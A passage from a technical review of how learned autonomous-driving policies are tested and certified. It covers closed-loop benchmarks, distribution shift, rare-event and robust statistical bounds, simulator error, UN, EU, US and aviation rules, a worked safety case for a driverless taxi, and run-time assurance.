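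Newer results agree less well. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested policies on NAVSIM and in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and renders the view from wherever the policy has driven. A policy called DrivoR scored 90.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM but 0.349 out of 1 in AlpaSim, while their own policy, Lao Siji, scored 88.7 and 0.907. Across the six policies with both scores, the rank correlation is −0.6. Part of this gap arises because only Lao Siji and the runner-up had trained on scenes from the data set used in AlpaSim.

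The failures still look like compounding errors. DrivoR scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes, and in 140 of those it left the road or its route. Lao Siji's training resembled DAgger, with a teacher correcting the policy's path from the states the policy reached. The policy scored zero in 91 scenes when trained on human recordings alone, and the corrections reduced that to about 35.

Tests on recordings can also fail to predict how a real car will behave. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied 72 artificial disturbances to camera and laser-scanner (LiDAR) data, such as rain, glare and missing points. They applied these to recordings, then injected disturbances into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat on a 450 m city street. For one system they tested, a steering network modeled on NVIDIA's, some disturbances that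 barely changed its output on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide, while others that changed its output a lot on recordings had little visible effect on the street.

### What the benchmarks contain

nuPlan tests planners that receive the true positions of other road users and a map. It simulates their driving in scenes from recorded traffic, where the other vehicles either replay the recording or react. interPlan adds 335 hand-built scenes with difficult interactions.

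NAVSIM uses camera images from real drives. Its original score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

where $NC$ is zero for most at-fault collisions and $DAC$ is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure time to collision, comfort and progress. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores $(5+2+4)/12\approx0.92$, or 92 points. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this version as open-loop, since the policy plans once and gets no feedback. The second version adds a follow-up stage with synthetic camera views from shifted positions, which tests recovery.

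Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where traffic reacts to the car. The routes cover 44 types of situation. Policies usually train on the same types, so a high score may reflect memorization. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore provides 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that CARLA's standard scenarios lack, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales across the road. Its 17 new scenario types cover changes in appearance, layout and required behavior, as well as harmless oddities that the car should ignore.

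AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey render reconstructed real scenes along the path the policy takes. Their images look more like real roads than CARLA's do, but in the AlpaSim tests above, the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion and did not react to the policy.

### Scores in ordinary and shifted conditions

By late 2026, the ordinary tests had become too easy to separate the best systems. On NAVSIM's standard test set, *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 94.8 for the human drivers' own paths. The system in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored 95.6.

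Results differ under shifted or harder conditions. The nuPlan figures below come from *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026), and the HUGSIM figures come from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026). The lower NAVSIM score comes from Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), who retrained DrivoR for *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*. The Fail2Drive rows show success rates, and the other rows show each benchmark's own score.

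| Benchmark | System | Ordinary | Shifted or harder | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan and interPlan | ExecDiffuser | 87.1 | 38.4 | Hand-built difficult interactions |
| NAVSIM, second version | DrivoR | 90.1 | 46.3 | Difficult scenes and shifted starting positions |
| HUGSIM | UniAD | 63.2 | 9.6 | Scenarios graded from easy to extreme |
| Fail2Drive | TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | One targeted change on the same route |
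| Fail2Drive | PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | One targeted change on the same route |

Only the Fail2Drive rows isolate the effect of a shift. The scenes in interPlan are also harder, so even an excellent driver might do worse in them. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, the seven learned policies lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. A rule-based expert with access to the simulator's true state succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. The team had extended this expert to handle the new scenarios, so its score shows that the routes are solvable, not that rules generalize better than learning.

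Better perception alone would not close this gap. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of all objects, yet its score fell more than that of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and LiDAR. When trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT's combined score fell by 69.5%. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports similar evidence from ordinary routes, where replacing a planner's true scene data with features learned from cameras lowered its driving score only from 64.7 to 61.4.

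*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores. Its system adds hand-designed skills, such as passing an obstacle, to a trained driving policy, and a language model decides when to use them. On Bench2Drive it reached a driving score of 97.7. On Fail2Drive, averaged over both halves, it raised the success rate of a policy called AutoMoT from 64% to 89%. But the last stage of development used records from Fail2Drive runs, so the benchmark was no longer new to the system. The version frozen before that stage reached 82%, which is the better measure of performance under shift.

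Errors in a test protocol can be as large as the shifts it is designed to measure. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the policy's steering and steers toward the next point on the route. Without this help, UniAD's score on ten routes fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. A program that ignored the cameras and drove toward the route points at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6. The default controller therefore hides the compounding errors that closed-loop tests are meant to reveal.

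### Five ways to test

| Method | Input | Output | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cities and weather | A fixed policy and scenarios from conditions excluded from development | A score for each condition | The policy works in these conditions |
| Perturbed dynamics | A simulator and ranges for load, grip or delay | Failure rate at each setting | The policy tolerates changes up to a stated size |
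| Adversarial search | Adjustable scenarios and a definition of failure | Particular failures | These failures can happen |
| Importance sampling | A model of ordinary traffic and a more dangerous version of it | Crash rate with a margin of error | The crash rate under the traffic model |
| Robust statistical verification | Failures in random runs and an ambiguity set | An upper limit on the failure rate | The limit holds for every distribution in the set |

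Held-out tests require strict separation between development and test data. *G2DP* (2026) maintains this separation by training a planner on nuPlan and testing it, without retraining, on 411 scenes of dense city traffic filmed by drones. Lao Siji also did well on Odyssey without further training, but its training data shared driving logs with 68 of the 100 Odyssey routes. Holding out whole cities avoids such overlaps, but a policy that succeeds in rain and in Boston separately may still fail when it rains in Boston.

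To test perturbed dynamics, engineers change one property and keep the rest of the scenario fixed. If the failure rate stays below 1% until tire grip falls to half its normal value and then climbs to 30%, they can compare that boundary with the operational design domain. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) applies the same idea to traffic situations. It measures separately whether a policy attempts a maneuver and whether it finishes without contact, because a single driving score can rank a policy that never stops above policies that stop correctly.

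Engineers could also use perturbed dynamics to test a certified radius, by varying mass, wind and grip within the limits that its proof assumes.

### Adversarial search and implausible scenarios

An adversarial search looks for scenarios in which the policy fails. It might vary when another car cuts in, simulate the result, and keep adjusting the timing to reduce the clearance. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses a learned traffic model instead. It compares how planners perform in ordinary traffic and when up to two other road users at a time behave adversarially.

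A failure found by the search proves that the policy can fail in the simulator, but it doesn't show how often the policy would fail. Finding no failure is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have missed the conditions that cause one.

Critics object that such scenarios may be implausible. A search can find a scenario in which a car swerves into the policy's path too late for anyone to avoid it, and fixing the policy for such cases may make it too cautious in normal traffic. Fail2Drive includes an extreme example, a wall across the road that usually shows a life-size picture of a road. The scores of the four strongest policies fell from nearly perfect to zero, but hardly any driver will ever meet such a wall.

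Engineers can filter out test scenarios that an expert with full information can't solve or that break physical limits on braking or steering. They can also check the traffic model against real data. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a standard that requires simulated traffic to match real traffic in crash and near-miss rates, speeds, following distances, and how often drivers yield.

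A stronger reply is that an implausible scenario can expose a weakness that also matters in plausible ones. TransFuser++ drove into the wall although its LiDAR could detect it. It also failed to stop reliably for trucks blocking the road, a situation that does occur, even when it had correctly recognized a vehicle there. Adversarial failures should therefore be investigated, but the objection is right about frequencies, because a failure can't be included in a crash-rate estimate until someone has estimated how likely the scenario is.

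### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) makes frequency the goal. It takes a distribution $P_0$ of ordinary traffic and asks how likely a run is to bring the car too close to a collision:

$$p_\gamma=P_0\big(f(X)\le\gamma\big)$$

Here $X$ is a random scenario, $f(X)$ is the smallest time to collision during the run, and $\gamma$ is a threshold.

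Plain random simulation is an inefficient way to estimate the probability $p$ of a rare event, because nearly all runs end without incident. With $n$ runs, the typical relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. For an event with a probability of 0.001, a relative error of 1% takes $10^7$ runs, as *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) points out.

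Importance sampling simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. If the simulator draws scenarios from a distribution $q$ in place of the ordinary distribution $p$, each crash counts with the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this to other vehicles that change into the tested car's lane.

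Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one of 10,000 ordinary runs, and engineers include it in half of 2,000 simulated runs. Each crash in these runs gets a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. If 100 of the 1,000 cut-in runs end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is

$$\frac{100\times0.0002}{2{,}000}=0.00001$$

or one in 100,000 runs, with a typical error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need around ten million runs for the same precision.

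The small error is misleading if the policy also crashes in ways the engineers did not expect. None of the other 1,000 runs crashed, but this shows with 95% confidence only that ordinary runs crash less than 0.3% of the time, a bound 300 times the estimated total crash rate. A single crash among them would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold. Importance sampling therefore works best when engineers already know most of the ways the policy fails, and adversarial search can help find them.

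The result also depends on $P_0$. If dangerous cut-ins are five times as common in a new city, they contribute five times as much to the crash rate.

### 3,000 runs without a failure

Distributionally robust verification allows for distribution shifts. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 independent runs from a test distribution and the policy completes all of them. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.999^{3{,}000}\approx5\%$. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound after $n$ runs without a failure is roughly $3/n$.

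This holds only if deployment has the same distribution of scenarios as the test. If the two distributions differ by up to 0.01 in total variation, then by definition the probability of any event, including failure, can rise by at most 0.01, so the limit becomes $0.1\%+1\%=1.1\%$. If instead no scenario becomes more than five times as likely, the failure rate can grow at most fivefold, so the limit becomes 0.5%.

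| Allowed difference between test and deployment | Limit after 3,000 runs | Limit after 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Total variation of at most 0.01 | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| No scenario more than five times as likely | 0.5% | 0.05% |

More runs barely improve the total variation limit, because the adversary can always devote 1% of deployment to scenarios in which the policy fails, even if the test never included them. The fivefold limit keeps falling with more runs, but its set only reweights cases, so it excludes any scenario missing from the test distribution.

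A Wasserstein set needs more information. If the policy passed all 3,000 runs with at least 0.5 m of clearance, and the distribution of clearances shifts by at most 0.01 m in order-1 Wasserstein distance, the upper limit on the failure rate is $0.1\%+0.01/0.5=2.1\%$. This assumption limits the shift in clearances, not in scenarios. To derive it from a limit on the shift in scenarios, engineers must know how quickly clearance can change with the scenario. If a policy brakes for a pedestrian at one position but not 10 cm further away, a tiny change in the scenario can cause a collision.

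The runs must also be independent of the policy's development. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the basic limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If the engineers then correct the policy, they need new runs to test it, because they have adapted the policy to the old ones and a clean result on those no longer supports any limit.

A limit of 0.1% per run also allows more failures per kilometer when runs are shorter. Fail2Drive routes average 219 m, so 3,000 runs cover 657 km, and the limit allows one failure every 219 km. Difficult situations are far more frequent on these routes than on normal roads, so engineers can't convert the result directly into a crash rate for a real car.

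### Checking the set against deployment data

The figures of 0.01 and five are assumptions that engineers can check once they have deployment data. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For example, engineers might compare 1,000 test drives with 1,000 deployment drives and find that the average following distance differs by 0.8 m. They then combine all 2,000 drives and, 999 times, split them at random into two groups and measure the difference again. If only four of these random splits give a difference of 0.8 m or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

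Engineers usually know that test and deployment conditions differ, but they need to determine whether the difference exceeds the radius. Suppose it rained in 10% of test runs and in 10.5% of 1,000 deployment drives. The margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so these data can't show whether the true change is below 0.01, or one percentage point. Showing that would require a margin well below one point, and 3,500 drives would only reduce the margin to about one point.

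Total variation covers every possible feature, and rain is only one of them. Data can therefore show that a set is too small, but in practice they can't prove that it is large enough. The fivefold limit is similarly hard to verify. If cut-ins occur in 30 of 3,000 test runs and 180 of 3,000 deployment drives, the best estimate is a sixfold increase, but the data are compatible with a fourfold to ninefold increase. The uncertainty is far greater for a situation that occurred only once in the test.

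Engineers can also use a detector to count drives that contain something unfamiliar. If it finds none in 3,000 deployment drives, then with 95% confidence such drives make up at most 0.1% of the total. This bound is only as reliable as the detector, and a detector trained on the same data as the policy may miss the same things.

When checks are repeated during operation, false alarms accumulate. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5% would require a daily rate of roughly 0.014%, which makes small shifts harder to detect. Tests designed for continuously arriving data lose less sensitivity.

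A fleet-wide test might detect within weeks that a city has more cyclists, but a car on an icy bridge has about a second to detect the ice, so it needs its own monitor. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) builds on monitors that predict how the current run will continue and whether it will break a formal rule, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles. As in the planner of Rahaman and colleagues, conformal calibration covers the prediction errors, with an allowance for a limited shift.

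### When data fall outside the set

If a monitor detects conditions outside the set, the car first has to reach a safe state, which it can do by slowing down, leaving more room or handing over to a simpler controller. ExecDiffuser, for example, switches to a gentle emergency maneuver when none of its candidate paths passes a safety check. Many learned policies lack such a fallback, which is why blocked roads caused so many failures in Fail2Drive.

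The car could also adapt its own driving network during use. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) does this when camera images are very noisy. On ten Bench2Drive routes, adaptation reduced the share of TransFuser++ runs with a collision from 70% to 40%, a difference of three routes. In separate tests on recordings, it worsened results in some scenarios. Adaptation also changes the policy, so 3,000 clean runs with the original version are weak evidence about the adapted one, unless those runs also included adaptation.

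If new data suggest a total variation of 0.03 instead of 0.01, engineers can keep the 3,000 runs and raise the limit to 3.1%. If that limit is too high, they can exclude the new conditions from the operational design domain, or add them to the test distribution and run fresh tests. Retraining the policy requires fresh tests in any case.

### Simulator error

All these calculations assume that a policy fails in simulation exactly when it would fail in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality. A simulator that is too easy misses real failures, while one with unrealistic flaws produces false alarms. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one aspect of the difference, such as sensor data, vehicle motion, system behavior and safety outcome. Realistic images alone don't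 establish that a policy will pass or fail the same tests on a road.

Replayed traffic commonly causes false alarms. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did in the recording, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and may hit the policy's car, although a real driver would probably have braked. *AETHER* (2026), a simulator with reactive road users, shows that replay testing systematically counts such collisions as policy failures.

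Engineers can measure one component's influence by replacing only that component. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) keeps the policy, traffic and physics fixed and replaces the camera image generator. If the results change, at least one of the two generators must have an error that affects the results. If they don't, both might share the same error, so a comparison with a real car is still necessary.

A bound on the difference between simulator and reality would be more useful for a certificate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives one from data. It bounds how far the simulator's prediction can be from the real system's behavior for each state and control input, and the bound holds everywhere with a stated probability. A designer could treat the difference as one more bounded model error. Deriving the bound requires known limits on how abruptly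 the systems' behavior changes with the state, and the bound covers only the machine's motion, not the appearance of a street or the behavior of pedestrians.

Track tests can bound how much simulator error affects the estimated failure rate. The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the probability that a run passes in simulation but fails in reality. Suppose engineers repeat 300 randomly chosen simulated runs with a real car and find no such mismatch. With 95% confidence, mismatches then occur in at most 1% of runs. Combined with the 3,000 simulated runs without failures, this bounds the real failure rate at $0.1\%+1\%=1.1\%$, with at least 90% confidence. Ten times as many simulated runs would lower the bound only to 1.01%, while ten times as many track runs would lower it to 0.2%.

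## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

A certificate in control theory is a theorem about how a machine behaves, whereas certification is a legal act. In Europe, an authority examines a vehicle type and approves it, and aviation works similarly. In the United States, the carmaker declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards. A theorem can be at most part of the evidence for either step, because the rules cover far more than how closely a car follows an expert's path.

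### The new UN rules for road vehicles

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that write the content into their own law. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, lists the United States, China, Japan and Europe among those voting in favor. Each country under the treaty for No. 26 should start adopting all or part of the text, or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

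Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect in late January 2027. The secretary of the responsible UN working group also expects it to take effect in January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The main document a manufacturer must submit is a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists three further duties: an audited safety management system, proof that simulations and other tests are credible, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that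 the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft set no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no particular technology, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

A manufacturer may put a theorem into its safety case. The rules don't specify how much weight a theorem should carry, so its value as evidence largely depends on whether the assessor can check it. The benchmark is a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A bound on how far a policy's behavior can differ from a human demonstrator's helps meet that benchmark only if the demonstrator was competent.

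Countries are still working out how to apply the rules to learned systems. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its paper, as summarized by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists three concerns: little visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident. A layered design would help a little with finding the cause, because investigators could use the adaptive controller's logs to check whether the car had responded to its steering as the model predicted. They could not use those logs to find out why the network chose that steering.

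The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's processes for data, verification and updates instead of AI tests on each product. The United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document*, which covers how to provide evidence, went to the World Forum in November.

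Another UN paper, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the principle that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field and that a retrained model is a new version that needs fresh validation. L1-DRAC should be consistent with this principle because its adaptation law has fixed coefficients and updates only an estimate of the current disturbance, much as cruise control updates the throttle. A car that retrains its driving network on the road would conflict with it.

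### Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU has had its own approval rules since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which gives an indicative safety target of one death per ten million hours of operation. This target is a useful benchmark for the safety argument below. Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h (automated valet parking).

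The valet parking rules are more concrete than the UN's. The car must avoid colliding with anything that is in its path or cuts into it. Tests include placing the smallest object the system is designed to detect behind a curve and just past the top of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria. A bound on the car's average distance from an expert's path would not help if the car failed to detect the object.

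Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorized self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on one, which by law must be "stated in objective terms" and come with objective test procedures. For example, two laboratories could measure whether a car stays within half a meter of the lane center in a specified crosswind, and they should get the same answer. A certificate fits this requirement badly because it depends on unknown forces staying below an assumed limit on every future drive, which no laboratory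 can measure. A manufacturer could still use the certificate's bound internally to judge whether every car it builds would pass the test.

Congress has considered requiring safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act would require them for automated vehicles generally. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* observes that this would create a federal standard unlike any other, because federal standards must be stated in objective terms. A second bill, described in Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, covers heavy trucks and other commercial vehicles, whose manufacturers would certify their own compliance. Neither bill was law when the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reviewed them in June.

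For now, federal oversight of driverless cars works mainly through exemptions, crash reports and recalls. A car without a steering wheel may need an exemption from existing standards, and one ground for granting it is that the car is at least as safe overall as an ordinary one. NHTSA now sets operating conditions that it can widen as the technology improves. A manufacturer that relied on a certified radius would have to recalculate it each time the conditions were widened, because new roads and speeds change the limits on the unknown forces.

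NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. Its follow-up on crash reports, which also cover driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The agency has dropped a proposed voluntary evaluation program, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It is also replacing its 2017 guidance chapter by chapter, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The new chapters may cover safety cases and advanced testing methods, among other topics.

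### Industry standards for the safety case

Three voluntary documents describe what a good safety case for a learned driving system contains.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case has to address, but it sets no numerical risk target. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service and used to check whether the safety case's claims still hold.

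ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers who follow the standard look for the conditions that trigger such weaknesses, which are known as functional insufficiencies. Its older companion, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both ISO standards to AI components in road vehicles. It covers requirements for training data, verification of the trained component and an argument that the component is safe enough. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

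All three documents require engineers to state their assumptions and support them with evidence, but none requires a proof about the closed-loop behavior of a learned policy. For a certified policy, most of the effort goes into stating and supporting those assumptions.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities traditionally check that every line of code can be traced to a requirement. A trained network's behavior comes from its data, so this method doesn't work for it. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) instead asks for evidence about the whole development process, including how engineers chose the data and how they verified that the model generalizes and is robust. EASA calls this learning assurance.

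The guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Behavior cloning and TaSIL are forms of supervised learning, so the specifications would cover a policy trained with either. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. However, EASA's overview from September 2026 lists only the first proposal.

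In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to the most autonomous class of systems, which operate with little or no human intervention. A drone that flies itself with a learned policy would belong to this class.

According to research sponsored by EASA, applicants still lack efficient, practical ways to show compliance. This gap is the most promising opportunity for theorems about learned policies. A bound on how a policy behaves away from its training data is the kind of evidence the agency is asking for, if the bound's assumptions hold for the actual aircraft.

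The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance in 2024. The roadmap sets out principles but does not by itself offer a route to approval. One principle distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. The other principles favor using industry standards and proceeding in small steps, starting with low-risk uses.

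The most important of those standards covers the development of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. It is a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A draft was open for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The European committee's work list also includes a study, due in mid-2027, of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

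No road or aviation authority is known to have accepted a distributional bound as evidence for approval. Researchers in the field describe this as a possibility. Hovakimyan writes that the combined planner and controller "can serve as a foundation" for certificates used in verification and validation, and the IEEE Systems Council's talk abstract *Safe Learning in Autonomous Systems* uses similar terms. The research flights with older L1 controllers don't set a precedent, because permission to test an aircraft is not approval of the theory behind its controller.

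### A safety argument for a driverless taxi

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a taxi on dry city streets below 40 km/h. A policy trained on human driving steers it, with an adaptive controller underneath. The EU's indicative target is one death per ten million hours. If one lane departure in a thousand were fatal, the safety case could claim:

*Within this domain, learning errors and disturbances make the taxi leave its lane at most once in 10,000 hours.*

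This would leave none of the target for other causes of death, so a real claim would have to be stricter.

10,000 hours contain 360 million moments, at ten per second. Adding up the risks at each moment supports the claim only if the chance of being out of lane at any one moment stays below about three in a billion. If the demonstrator stayed within 10 cm of the lane center, a taxi with 85 cm to spare can leave its lane only when the imitation gap reaches 75 cm.

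DRIP's bound limits only the expected gap, so it is of little use here. L1-DRAC's probability bound can in principle reach three in a billion with $p=10$, but this requires a known limit on the twentieth moment of the taxi's state and a radius of at most about 28 cm, even before allowing for learning errors. Nobody has published a certified radius for any real vehicle.

Even with such a radius, the manufacturer would have to support each assumption separately:

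| What has to be true | Evidence | Existing requirement it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator drove well | Review of the recordings | UN benchmark of a competent driver; data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Unknown forces stay within their growth limits | Measurements of load, wind and grip | Search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448 |
| The nominal taxi contracts under the learned policy | Calculation from the model and the trained network | Verification of AI components in ISO/PAS 8800; EASA's robustness evidence |
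| Sensors are accurate and fast enough | Errors and delays measured in all permitted weather | Sensor limitations in ISO 21448 |
| The software carries out the equations correctly | Code review, timing analysis, injected faults | ISO 26262; DO-178C for aircraft |
| The taxi is inside its operational design domain | A monitor and a tested response to leaving the domain | UN safety case; EASA's declared operational domain |
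| All of this stays true in service | Fleet data | UN in-service monitoring; indicators in UL 4600 |

The evidence for an assumption can easily become the weakest part of the argument, as the growth limits show. Suppose engineers measure the unknown forces on 60 randomly chosen drives and never find them above the limit. They can then be 95% confident that the forces exceed the limit on at most 5% of drives. The theorem guarantees nothing on those drives, so the figure of three in a billion doesn't apply to them. Lowering the 5% bound to three in a billion by measurement alone would take around a billion drives.

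A better approach is to enforce the limit. The taxi could weigh its passengers and luggage and not start when overloaded, stop service above a certain wind speed, and check its tires every night. Engineers then need evidence that the scale and wind gauge work, which they know how to get. A limit on grip is harder to enforce because the car usually can't detect a slippery patch until it is driving on it.

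The theorem requires contraction everywhere and leaves out sensor noise and delay, so someone would have to extend the proof before good evidence about the taxi could be enough for contraction and sensor accuracy.

Software errors can break the bound in less obvious ways. In the earlier lane example, the adaptation law multiplies the prediction error by 99.5, a factor calculated for a sampling period of 10 ms. If the computer misses one sample, the error builds up for 20 ms, and the correct factor would be 49.5. Because the controller still uses 99.5, it estimates a new 0.3 m/s side wind as about 0.6 m/s. A timing analysis can reveal this problem, which a proof about the equations can't.

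Fleet data are most useful if they test the assumptions directly. The adaptive controller already records its prediction error, so an operator could check daily how close the estimated push came to the assumed limit. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has tested indicators for general traffic on US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

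If the policy were retrained, the measurements of wind and load would still be valid, but the engineers would have to check contraction again and recalculate the radius. If one company supplied the policy and another the controller, they would also have to agree on who is responsible for the combined bound. A British paper on approving automated driving systems separately from the vehicle raises the same difficulties, warning that requirements are hard to split, suppliers may withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear.

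This argument does not cover most of what worries regulators. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to recognize flares, smoke and traffic cones. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency called this a "functional insufficiency", the term used in ISO 21448, and not a rare edge case. A taxi could have a tiny tracking error and still drive into a fire scene. The bound also does not cover missed pedestrians, right of way, hacking or the reactions of other drivers.

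### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a monitor tracks the car's state, and when the car comes too close to the edge of a safe region, a switch transfers control from the learned policy to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. They therefore don't have to prove anything about the learned policy. The best-known version is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for using run-time assurance in aircraft, describes the monitor, the switch, one or more recovery functions and a component that checks the incoming data. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system works on the same principle, except that the unverified controller is a human pilot. The system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

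The guarantee is that the machine stays in the safe region whatever the policy does. It requires a monitor that measures the state correctly, a switch that acts in time, and a backup that can recover from every state in which it might take over.

In the lane example, suppose the policy could move the car sideways at up to 1 m/s. If the monitor and the switch together take 0.3 seconds, the car moves 30 cm before the backup takes over. A backup that slows the sideways motion at 2 m/s² needs another 25 cm. The car has 85 cm to spare, so the monitor has to switch as soon as the car is 30 cm off center.

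Wind reduces this threshold. If it can push the car 30 cm away from where the backup's model predicts, the threshold falls to zero, and the backup would have to drive all the time. In the earlier example, an adaptive controller with a bandwidth of 5 radians per second cut the effect of such a wind to 8 cm, which would raise the threshold to 22 cm. The two methods complement each other because the adaptive controller makes the car behave more like the model engineers used to verify the backup.

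Run-time assurance protects against a policy with the wrong slope, an error the adaptive controller doesn't correct. It could also supply the limit on the worst deviation that DRIP's proof lacks. But combining run-time assurance with the adaptive controller takes extra work. An adaptive controller underneath the backup becomes part of the trusted system, so engineers have to verify it as carefully as the backup. Switching between controllers can also destroy contraction, even if the car's trajectories contract under each one separately, unless both controllers shrink the same measure of distance or switches are rare enough.

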